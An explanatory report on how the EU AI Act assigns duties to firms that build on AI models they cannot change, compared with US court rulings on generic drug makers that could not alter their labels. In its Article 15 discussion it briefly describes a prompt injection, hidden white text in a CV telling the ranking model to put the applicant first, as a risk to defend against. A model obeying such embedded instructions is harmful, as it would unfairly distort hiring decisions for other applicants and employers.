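# Obligations on firms that cannot modify the AI model they deploy

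## What the law asks of a firm that runs another company's AI model

Many companies sell or use software built on another company's AI model, which only that company can change. Suppose a recruitment-software firm with a dozen employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a vacancy and the applicants' CVs, and the tool sends them to a large language model (an AI model trained on very large amounts of text, which answers in text) that the firm rents from its developer. The employer gets back a list of candidates ranked from strongest to weakest. Under European Union law, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, vouch for its accuracy and tell employers how to interpret its rankings, even though it did not make the model and cannot change it.

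Generic drug makers in the United States have faced a problem similar to that of firms deploying an AI model they cannot modify. State law required them to warn patients of a drug's dangers, while federal law forbade them to change the label they had copied from the brand-name product. American courts have therefore already had to decide what a company owes when it depends on someone else to meet its duty.

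### The chain from model developer to employer

The software firm cannot alter the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets these numbers through repeated small adjustments. No single number corresponds to a rule such as "favour applicants with a degree", so a company that wants to correct a flaw in the model itself has to change the weights, usually by training it further.

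The firm can use the model only through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program calls on another. The firm's software sends a CV and written instructions to someone else's server, where the model runs, and receives an answer. The model's weights never leave that server. The firm decides which model to call, what instructions to send with each CV and what to do with the answer.

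Up to four companies are involved between the model's training and its use on an applicant. The model developer trains the model and controls its weights. A cloud host runs the model in its data centres and sells access to it, though some developers host their own models. The software firm builds the tool, and the employer uses it. The employer typically has a contract with the software firm but not with the model developer.

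Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a recruitment tool with the software developers and compliance staff of a bank, and divided its work into five stages. The tool first parses the job description and the CVs, extracting structured facts even though every applicant lays out a CV differently. It then encodes the text as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It scores each applicant either by computing how close the CV's vector is to the vacancy's (commonly using the cosine of the angle between them) or by asking a language model for a judgement. Finally, it sorts the applicants into a shortlist, and a recruiter decides. In the case they chose, the rented model does the parsing, encoding and scoring with no extra training. Older tools counted weighted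 keywords, so a recruiter could trace a low score to a missing word, but with a language model even the software firm may be unable to trace a score in this way.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out most fully how duties are divided along the AI supply chain, though Colorado and some other American states have passed laws on AI in hiring. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the full text with the changes marked.

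The Act assigns duties by role. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither definition depends on who trained the underlying model. The software firm built the ranking tool and sells it under its own name, so it is the provider of an AI system, and the employer is the deployer. The model developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. Providers of such models have a separate, shorter set of duties, chiefly documentation under Article 53.

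People in the industry would say that the software firm "deploys" the model, but the Act uses "deployer" more narrowly. In this report, "deploying firm" means any company that builds on or uses a model whose weights it cannot change, which includes both the software firm and the employer. Under the Act, one company can also be both provider and deployer. For example, a bank that builds a CV ranker on a rented model for its own personnel department puts that system into service under its own name and then uses it. Punzi and colleagues likewise read the Act as making the company that integrates the rented model responsible for the final compliance of a high-risk system.

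Most of these duties apply to systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists the sensitive uses that fall into this category, including recruitment tools intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. A program that copied dates and job titles from CVs into a table might be exempt, provided the firm documented its reasoning and registered the system.

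The ranking tool almost certainly does not qualify for the exemption, which never covers a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is close to the textbook case of profiling in EU data protection law. Having a person make the final choice does not change much. The lawyer Angene (2026) reported in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that, under the Commission's draft, a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. Commentary published by Mondaq on the same draft adds that systematic reliance on AI rankings or candidate scores can be enough.

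### What the software firm owes as provider

Before selling a high-risk tool, a provider must meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, set up a quality management system, write technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment (which shows that the tool meets the requirements) and affix the CE mark. Articles 9, 13 and 15 are the hardest for a firm that rents its model to meet.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks its monitoring finds after sale, and adopt measures against the risks it has identified. Before sale, it must also test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

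For the CV ranker, the risk file might record that the tool marks down applicants with a gap in their employment history, which would disadvantage women more than men. The firm would set a limit in advance, perhaps that adding a two-year gap to an otherwise identical CV may not move it by more than two places in a hundred on average. It would then compare how the tool ranks CVs with and without the gap. To check for differences by ethnicity or disability, the firm may need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, which legislators added in 2026, lets a provider process such data for this purpose, but only exceptionally and where other data, including synthetic records, would not be enough.

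The measures come in an order of preference. The firm must eliminate or reduce a risk through design and development as far as is technically feasible, control what it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Any risk that remains must be one the firm judges acceptable.

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that may reasonably be mitigated through the development or design of the system, or through adequate technical information. The "system" includes the firm's choice of model, its instructions, its filters and the human checks it builds in, so there are few faults in another company's model that the firm can do nothing about. The article does not specify whose abilities determine what is "technically feasible". Article 8 refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which suggests an objective standard rather than one based on what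 a small firm with API access can do. If that reading is right, the firm may have to switch to a better model, or keep the tool off the market, when a more capable company could have reduced the risk.

Article 13 requires the tool to be transparent enough for employers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions for use. The firm already knows enough to write the parts on the tool's intended purpose, human oversight measures, maintenance needs, and how to collect and read its logs. It needs to test the tool to state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that may lower it. The developer has the information about the training data.

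Some of these requirements are conditional. "Where applicable", the firm must give details of how the tool can help explain its output. "When appropriate", it must give figures for particular groups of people, or relevant information about training data. The requirements to state the accuracy level and the foreseeable risks have no such qualifier, so they apply even to a firm that knows little about its model.

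The instructions must also describe any changes to the tool that the firm had planned at the time of its conformity assessment. A firm with API access can plan its own changes but not the developer's. If the developer puts a new version of the model behind the same API, the rankings may shift suddenly even though the software firm has changed nothing.

That possibility also matters for Article 15, which requires the tool to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The firm must declare its accuracy figures in the instructions. Nobody has settled what accuracy means for a ranking of job applicants. The firm could measure agreement with experienced recruiters, who have biases of their own, or the later performance of the people hired, but it would not know how the rejected applicants would have performed. The Act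 does not set a method of measurement, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Robustness means resilience to errors and faults, and Article 15 allows a provider to achieve it through backups. A firm that rents its model could keep a second model from another developer in reserve. For cybersecurity, the firm must take measures, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. For example, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV instructing the model to rank him first. The firm can strip hidden text before the CV reaches the model, but it has no comparable way to search the developer's training data for poison.

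A provider that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, so if the software firm turns over €2 million a year, its maximum fine is €60,000. In setting the amount, the authority must consider how responsible the firm is, given the technical and organisational measures it took. The firm would probably argue at that stage that only the model developer could have fixed the fault. Complying with Article 20 may hurt the firm more than the fine, because a provider with reason to think that its tool does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A firm without the model's weights may be unable to correct the tool, but it can always take it off the market.

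### What the employer owes as deployer

The employer's duties under Article 26 are lighter, and the drafters limited some of them to what the employer controls.

| Employer's duty under Article 26 | Limited to what the employer controls? | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool according to its instructions (26(1)) | No | Rank applicants only for the kinds of job the instructions cover |
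| Assign competent, trained people with authority and support to oversee it (26(2)) | No | A recruiter who can overrule a ranking |
| Ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative (26(4)) | Yes | The vacancy text and the CVs it uploads; not what the software firm adds to them |
| Monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions (26(5)) | No | Watch for odd or lopsided shortlists and report them to the firm |
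| Suspend use and notify the firm and the authority if there is reason to suspect a risk (26(5)) | No | Stop ranking and go back to reading CVs |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months (26(6)) | Yes | Only logs that the employer can reach |
| Inform the people concerned (26(7), 26(11)) | No | A notice to applicants; for tools used on staff, also to workers and their representatives |

Both limits concern things a company may not hold. The duties of oversight, monitoring and suspension have no such limit and seem not to need one, since a recruiter can ignore a ranking and an employer can switch the tool off without access to the weights. But the employer may have no reason to do either. It monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the software firm's instructions contain no warnings, the employer has little to look for. It must suspend use only when it has reason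 to consider that the tool presents a risk. Article 14 is meant to help by requiring the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, override it and stop it, but a provider can pass on only the limitations it knows about.

Under Article 19, the provider, like the deployer, must keep logs only if they are under its control. Neither duty covers a record held only by the model developer or the cloud host, such as which version of the model answered on a given day. The software firm can narrow this gap by logging every call and answer itself, and Article 12 already requires that a high-risk tool be capable of automatic logging.

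Article 86 also gives anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer, here the employer, of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This requires less than an account of how the model arrived at its score. An employer could probably comply by explaining that the tool ranked the applicant 140th of 300 and that the recruiter read only the first fifty CVs. It would have more trouble explaining why the tool ranked her 140th.

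An adviser writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that many deployers read the Act's obligations for providers and conclude that compliance is the vendor's job. The report reflects one adviser's experience with clients and predates the 2026 amendments, but the mistake is a natural one for a company that bought a finished product. A private employer does not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which applies mainly to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and users of credit-scoring and some insurance tools.

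### How a firm changes role

A company can become a provider unintentionally. Article 25(1) makes a distributor, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk (European Commission, *Article 25*, current consolidated text).

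A staffing agency that resells the CV ranker under its own brand becomes the provider, although the agency and the software firm may agree by contract to allocate the obligations differently. A company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose has no such option under Article 25. An employer that reconfigures the ranker to reject the bottom half of applicants automatically has probably made a substantial modification, because the software firm never planned for that use.

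The rule on changed purpose can apply to employers that never bought a recruitment tool. If a personnel department gives an office chatbot standing instructions for scoring applicants and uses it for every vacancy, it may have made the chatbot a high-risk system, and the employer would then have to meet Articles 8 to 15. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate with the employer under Article 25(2) unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The recruitment-software firm is a provider without any of these triggers because it sold a high-risk system under its own name from the start.

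The Act is less clear about what happens when the developer updates the rented model. It defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on who makes the change, so an unannounced update to the model could be a substantial modification of the CV ranker. On a literal reading of Article 25(1), the developer, as a third party, would then become the ranker's provider. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this. The Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on both the value chain and substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a European policy research centre.

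Fine-tuning raises the question of whether a firm has become the provider of a model as well as of a system. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Some developers sell this as a service. The customer supplies examples and gets access to its own altered copy, still without seeing the weights. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after fine-tuning, or which changes create a new model, and that the Commission has tried to address this with guidelines. Under their main test, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a firm may become a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

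Fine-tuning by a small firm falls far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on 10,000 CVs of 2,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, therefore takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁷, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹, operations. If the developer used 10²⁵ operations for the original training, the figure above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the threshold would be a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The firm would have to do about 90,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach it.

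A firm that integrates a model without modifying it has only the duties for AI systems, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's reading of the 2025 draft of these guidelines. The final version is not legally binding, but the European Commission describes it as the interpretation that will guide enforcement. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Staying below the threshold does not reduce the duties for the CV ranker. Fine-tuning the model after launch could also count as a substantial modification of the ranker, which would require a new conformity assessment.

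### When the duties begin

Articles 9, 13, 15 and 26 do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including the CV ranker. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, which are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

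The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and complying without them would have cost much more than expected. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of this support. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, as CERRE notes, so the duties will apply from December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. The right to an explanation in Article 86 was not postponed. However, it depends on the high-risk classification rules, which do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

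Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before their starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, the date of the first unit's sale counts for all later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment firm that launches its candidate-ranking system in 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore sell it for years without meeting Articles 9, 13 or 15. But developers retire old models, and if moving to the replacement counts as a significant design change, the developer's retirement date determines when the firm must comply.

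### Permission, ability and knowledge

A deploying firm that pleads "we could not have fixed that" may mean one of three quite different things.

A firm may lack permission to change the product. Generic drug makers, for example, could easily have printed a stronger warning, but federal law forbade it. Nothing in the AI Act forbids the software firm to improve its ranker, although its contract with the model developer may restrict what it does with the model.

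The software firm may lack the technical ability to comply because it cannot change the model's weights, which sit on a server it does not control. This makes it hard to reduce a risk at its source, the preferred approach under Article 9, or to guarantee consistent performance, as Article 15 requires. The firm can still rewrite its instructions to the model, filter the results or rent a different model.

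The firm may also not know what data the model was trained on, what the developer's tests found, or that a new version has just gone live. These gaps weaken the instructions the firm writes under Article 13, and so weaken the monitoring that the employer must do under Article 26.

A firm can lack knowledge of a model or control over it without lacking both. An employer may know that its hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks but be unable to correct it. A company that downloads a model with freely available weights can change every weight and still not know what data the model was trained on.

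## Why generic drug makers could not be sued over their warnings

The case that settled what the federal ban on changing generic labels meant for injured patients concerned metoclopramide. Doctors prescribe this drug, which speeds food through the digestive system, for acid reflux and for a stomach disorder that diabetes can cause.

### Metoclopramide and its label

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved metoclopramide tablets in 1980 under the brand name Reglan, and other companies began selling generic copies in 1985. Evidence gradually built up that long-term use can cause tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible disorder of involuntary movement. The Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), the main decision on generic warnings, cites research in which up to 29 per cent of patients who took the drug for several years developed the condition.

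From 1985 the label warned that tardive dyskinesia might develop, and the package insert added that nobody had evaluated treatment beyond 12 weeks. In 2004, at the request of Reglan's maker, the FDA approved a firmer statement that treatment should not exceed 12 weeks. In 2009 the FDA ordered a black box warning, its strongest kind, which told doctors to avoid treatment beyond 12 weeks in all but rare cases.

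Doctors prescribed Reglan to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and to Julie Demahy in 2002. Their pharmacists gave them generic metoclopramide instead, as state law allowed. Both women took it as directed for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia. They sued the companies that made their tablets, Mensing under Minnesota law and Demahy under Louisiana law.

The two states have much the same rule in tort law, which lets injured people claim damages. A manufacturer that knows or should know of a danger in its product must warn users adequately. The women alleged that the generic makers knew or should have known that the risk was far greater than the label indicated, and that none of them had changed the label. The companies accepted that, if this was true, state law required a stronger label.

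### The duty of sameness

Since 1962, federal law has required a company that wants to sell a new drug to prove that the drug is safe and effective and that its proposed label is accurate and adequate, which takes long and costly clinical trials. At first the same rules applied to copies. In 1984 Congress passed the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, which let the maker of a copy rely on the original drug's trials. The copy must normally have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the brand-name drug, and it must be bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to the same extent. Its label must also be the same as the one the FDA approved for the brand-name drug.

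Under this last requirement, the duty of sameness, the brand-name maker is responsible for the accuracy and adequacy of the label, and the generic maker is responsible for matching it. That is sensible on the day of approval, since a company that has run no trials of its own has little basis for rewriting the results of someone else's. It is less obviously sensible twenty years later, when many patients have taken the generic and new harms may have come to light. The FDA's position was that the labels must match at all times, and its regulations allow it to withdraw approval from a generic drug whose label no longer does.

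### Why a patient could sue the brand-name maker

Two years before it decided the metoclopramide case, the Court let a patient sue a brand-name maker over an FDA-approved label.

Companies defend such suits by arguing pre-emption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state rule that conflicts with it has no effect. Sometimes Congress expressly displaces state law in a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* (2013), Congress did so for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. Without such a clause, a company can still win by showing that it could not obey federal and state law at once, which is called impossibility pre-emption. In the textbook hypothetical, federal law forbids growers to market avocados with more than 7 per cent oil, and a state bars any avocado with less than 8 per cent.

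In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her local clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, by "IV push", which means injecting it directly into a vein. Phenergan causes gangrene if it enters an artery, as it did in Levine's case, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates this risk, because the saline that starts the drip will not flow properly if the catheter is in the wrong place. Phenergan's label warned of gangrene and amputation after injection into an artery, but did not specifically warn about the push method. A Vermont jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic.

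In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument that it could not have changed a label whose exact text the FDA had approved. A company normally needs FDA approval before it changes a label, but under the changes-being-effected process, a manufacturer that wants to add or strengthen a warning may start using the new label as soon as it files its application. The FDA can reject the change afterwards.

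Wyeth replied that the exception covers only newly acquired information. The Court pointed out that the FDA counts new analyses of old data as newly acquired information. Levine had shown at least 20 earlier cases in which a Phenergan injection led to gangrene and amputation, and Wyeth learned of the first in 1967. Wyeth could have analysed these reports as they accumulated and strengthened the warning on its own. The Court held that, under federal drug law, the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

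A brand-name maker could still avoid liability if it had "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. Wyeth had no such evidence. It had proposed different wording in 1988, and the FDA had eventually told it to keep the existing text, but the Vermont courts found that the proposed wording was no stronger. The Court returned to this test in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) to resolve differences among the lower courts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions on Impossibility Preemption*. The company must now show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

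Wyeth also argued that juries would upset the balance of risks and benefits struck by an expert agency. The Court found no sign that Congress agreed. Federal drug law gives injured patients no claim to damages, and Congress had left state lawsuits alone for 70 years, presumably because it thought they compensated patients adequately.

### What a generic maker could do "independently"

Mensing and Demahy needed to show that the generic makers, like Wyeth, could have strengthened their labels. They proposed two ways.

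The FDA told the Court that a generic maker may use the changes-being-effected process only to match an updated brand-name label or to follow the agency's instructions. A company that strengthened its warning on its own would no longer have the same label as the brand-name drug, and would break the law under which it sold the drug.

The other was a "Dear Doctor" letter, which drug companies send to doctors and other health professionals. The FDA treats these letters as labelling, so one with substantial new warnings would have been inconsistent with the approved label. Letters from the generic makers alone might also have led doctors to conclude, wrongly, that the generic was riskier than the brand-name drug.

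The Court deferred to the FDA on both points because the agency's readings of its own regulations were not plainly wrong. The four dissenters agreed on both points, so all nine justices accepted that no generic maker could lawfully have issued a stronger warning by itself.

The remaining option was to ask the FDA for a better label. The FDA maintained that a generic maker with reason to think its label inadequate had to propose a better one. If the agency agreed, it would work with the brand-name maker on a new label, which the generic makers would then adopt. The FDA traced this duty to the statute's ban on inadequate warnings and said it had explained the duty in a 1992 notice. The companies replied that the notice created no duty and that there was no evidence of any generic maker ever acting on one. The Court assumed without deciding that the duty existed, and still ruled for the companies.

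Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a majority of five, gave two reasons. First, state law required a safer label, so a company that only wrote to the FDA to ask for one would still have breached Minnesota law. Second, the test was whether the company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it", and it could not have changed the label alone. Thomas conceded that a letter might eventually have led to a safer label, but the FDA would have had to find the evidence sufficient, negotiate with the brand-name maker and see an adequate change through, a sequence he compared to the board game Mouse Trap.

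He defended the test by extending the patients' logic. If a court must consider what others might have done had the company asked, then the company could also have asked the FDA to rewrite its regulations or Congress to amend the statute. Hardly any conflict between state and federal law would then be real. Four of the five justices added a historical argument. Eighteenth-century legislatures used clauses beginning "notwithstanding" to tell courts that they should not strain to reconcile new laws with old ones, and the Constitution's supremacy clause contains such a phrase. Justice Anthony Kennedy did not join that part, so it lacked a majority.

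Thomas phrased the test broadly, but the Court's holding was narrower. Compliance in this case depended on the federal government's "special permission and assistance", which depended on an agency's judgement, and the majority said this was enough to decide the case. It acknowledged that in other cases it may be hard to tell whether a company can act independently enough.

Thomas also admitted that the result made little sense from the two women's point of view, since they could have sued the maker of Reglan under *Levine* if their pharmacists had dispensed it as prescribed. He attributed the difference to Congress, which had regulated brand-name and generic manufacturers differently and could change the law if it wished.

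### Justice Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had excused the companies from proving their defence. A defendant that claims pre-emption has to prove it, and the Court had called impossibility a "demanding" defence only two years earlier. The generic makers had shown only that they might have been unable to comply, because they had never asked the FDA for a stronger label. The agency might well have agreed to one in time to warn Mensing and Demahy.

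She also thought the brand-name case differed less than the majority claimed. Wyeth could add a new warning immediately, but the FDA could then have rejected it, so Wyeth also needed the agency's consent to keep the warning. Despite this uncertainty, the Court had allowed Levine's claim and required Wyeth to prove what the FDA would have done. Sotomayor would have required the same of the generic makers.

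Her answer to Thomas's point about Congress is, to my mind's eye of the argument, the best part of the opinion.

Courts can fairly easily distinguish a generic maker asking the FDA for a stronger label from a company asking Congress to amend a statute. The generic maker is using an existing procedure, which the majority itself assumed was mandatory, while the company is seeking a change in the law.

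Sotomayor's rule would not have made generic makers liable for every inadequate label. It required a company to propose a stronger warning to the FDA before arguing that the FDA would have refused it. The company would have had a complete defence if the FDA had refused the proposal, had not yet answered when the patient fell ill, or had already considered the same evidence and left the warning unchanged. The makers of metoclopramide said the last of these applied to them, a question Sotomayor would have left to the trial courts.

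She then considered what generic makers knew or had a duty to find out. Hatch-Waxman excused them from clinical trials but not from monitoring patients afterwards. A generic maker must keep written procedures for collecting and evaluating reports of harm, and must review reports from any source. If a report describes a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, the company must send it to the FDA within 15 days and investigate promptly. It reports most other reactions quarterly or yearly. Each year it must also summarise significant new information that might affect the drug's safety or labelling, and describe what it has done or plans to do in response. The head of the industry's trade association had told Congress in 1983 that this was "an obligation to be in this business".

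A generic maker could therefore be well placed to learn that its label was wrong even though it could not change it. Before *Mensing*, the threat of a lawsuit gave it a reason to act on what it learned. After the ruling, it had only its federal duties, which the FDA has limited staff to enforce.

Generics had grown from an estimated 19 per cent of drugs sold in 1984 to 75 per cent of prescriptions dispensed in 2009, so the ruling affected most American patients. Some states require pharmacists to substitute a generic unless the doctor objects, and insurers often favour the cheaper product, so many patients cannot choose the brand-name version that would let them sue. Sotomayor also cited studies showing that between a third and a half of generic drugs no longer had a brand-name equivalent on the market, so no company still selling those drugs would be liable for an inadequate warning.

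The majority answered that the problem was rare. According to the FDA, genuinely new information about old drugs seldom appears, because patents usually keep generics off the market until doctors have years of experience with the original. That may be true in general, but it fits metoclopramide poorly, since the drug's black box warning came 24 years after the first generic.

### Why the Court would not tell a firm to stop selling

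A company that cannot change its label can still stop selling the drug. The appeals court in Mensing's case had made this argument, noting that nobody compelled the generic makers to sell metoclopramide. The two women did not press the point in the Supreme Court, and Sotomayor left it aside. The Court considered the argument two years later in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett and Its Implications* (Wolfman and King, 2013) describes the case in detail.

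In December 2004 Karen Bartlett's doctor prescribed Clinoril, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for her shoulder. Her pharmacist in New Hampshire dispensed sulindac, a generic version made by Mutual. Within months she developed a rare reaction that destroys the skin, and she lost skin or had open wounds on 60 to 65 per cent of her body. She was tube-fed for a year and became legally blind. Mutual's label listed the reaction as a possible side effect, but the company did not move it to the "Warnings" section until after an FDA recommendation in 2006.

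Her claim over the warning failed because her doctor admitted he had not read it. She went to trial instead on the claim that the drug's design was defective, and the jury awarded her $21.06 million. Mutual appealed, and the federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The judges reasoned that Mutual could not alter the drug or its label but could obey New Hampshire law by not selling sulindac there.

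The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito began with New Hampshire law, under which courts decide whether a product is unreasonably dangerous by weighing its usefulness, its danger, and the presence and effectiveness of a warning. Mutual could therefore comply by changing either the drug or its label. Federal law forbade it to change the drug, and sulindac is such a simple molecule that chemists could not have altered it anyway. Mutual could not strengthen the label either, because the Court had already held in *Mensing* that federal law barred generic makers from doing so.

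Alito rejected the argument that a company could comply with both laws by leaving the market, because it would make the impossibility doctrine "all but meaningless". In every case where the Court had found impossibility, the company could have avoided the conflict by ceasing to do business. The avocado grower could keep his fruit out of the state with the 8 per cent rule, and the makers of metoclopramide could have stopped making it. A company caught between two laws, he wrote in a passage quoted by the insurance-law blog InsureReinsure, is "not required to cease acting altogether in order to avoid liability".

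This argument is about preserving a legal doctrine, and it leaves open whether it would have been reasonable to ask Mutual to stop selling the drug. By 2004 the FDA had received 134 reports of the skin reaction in patients taking sulindac, which had one of the highest reporting rates among drugs of its type, and patients with shoulder pain had other painkillers to choose from. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider that cannot correct a non-compliant system is expected to withdraw or disable it.

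Justice Stephen Breyer, in one of two dissents, argued that it was not literally impossible for Mutual to obey both laws, because it could have left New Hampshire, or stayed and paid damages as a cost of doing business. He accepted that a state should not be able to drive a valuable medicine from the market, but thought courts could prevent this by asking, for each drug, whether the state's rule would seriously undercut what Congress was trying to achieve. In his view, the more useful the drug, the stronger the case for pre-emption. Alito replied that a duty imposed by a court is as binding as one in a statute, so a company that pays damages has breached its duty, not complied with it.

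Sotomayor dissented again, concluding that the Court had left "a seriously injured customer without any remedy" (quoted in Singh, 2013, *Details*, SCOTUSblog). The majority did leave one theoretical opening. Under a rule of absolute liability, a company pays for every injury its product causes, whether or not it could have done anything differently. Such a rule spreads the cost of accidents without requiring anyone to change a label, so it might not conflict with federal law. The Court did not decide whether it would, because New Hampshire had no such rule.

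### Claims that survived

The main surviving claim is that a generic maker failed to adopt an updated brand-name label. Under the FDA's reading of its own regulations, a generic maker may use the changes-being-effected process to copy the updated label, and the duty of sameness requires it to. A company that keeps using the old label therefore breaks federal law as well as state law, and cannot argue that the two conflict.

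Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether patients can sue a generic maker for failing to copy an updated brand-name label, so a patient's chances depend partly on where she sues. In 2004 the maker of Reglan, the brand-name version of metoclopramide, added the sentence limiting treatment to 12 weeks, and some patients alleged that their generic maker never copied it. In *Fulgenzi v. PLIVA* (2013), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, allowed such a claim to proceed. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a similar one the same year in *Morris v. PLIVA*. It reasoned that a patient who sues over a mismatch between the two labels is in effect trying to enforce the federal duty of sameness, which is the government's job.

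Even where courts allow patients to sue a generic maker for not copying an update to the brand-name label, the claim can hold the maker only to the brand-name wording, so it does not help a patient injured before the update. The patient must also show that the missing wording would have made a difference, which Bartlett could not have done because her doctor had not read the label. If the brand-name maker has left the market, there may be no update to copy.

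Claims over a contaminated or wrongly mixed batch also survive, because federal law forbids those faults too. Some patients have sued the brand-name maker over a generic copy it did not make, under a theory called innovator liability. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings, but it later withdrew the proposal, and the rule for those makers has not changed.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on pesticide warnings

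On 25 June 2026 the Court decided another case about warnings, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two, according to the law firm Dechert.

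The ruling rests on a clause in federal pesticide law that forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Because this express clause decided the case, the Court did not consider impossibility, the ground on which the generic makers had won. Congress has written similar clauses for medical devices, over-the-counter medicines and cosmetics, but not for prescription drugs, so the rules for brand-name and generic prescription drugs stand.

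*Durnell* shows that a company can be safe from such suits even if it does not copy another firm's product. Monsanto developed Roundup and wrote the label it submitted for approval, yet it won protection that Wyeth had not. The Court relied on Congress's wish for one label nationwide and did not consider whether Monsanto could change the product. Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, who had both dissented in the generic drug cases, joined the majority.

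Durnell also argued that regulators respond slowly to new evidence and that lawsuits make up for the delay, much as Sotomayor had argued about drugs. The Court answered that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm to the EPA, and that outsiders can petition the agency and challenge its decisions in court. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), by lawyers who defend manufacturers, argues that this reasoning should also defeat many claims that a medical device maker failed to warn of dangers discovered after approval. Lower courts have not yet settled how broadly the Court's reasoning applies.

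Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She did address impossibility, and thought the defence would have failed because, in her reading, federal law allowed Monsanto to add a cancer warning without first getting the EPA's approval.

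## The case for placing the duties on whoever controls the model

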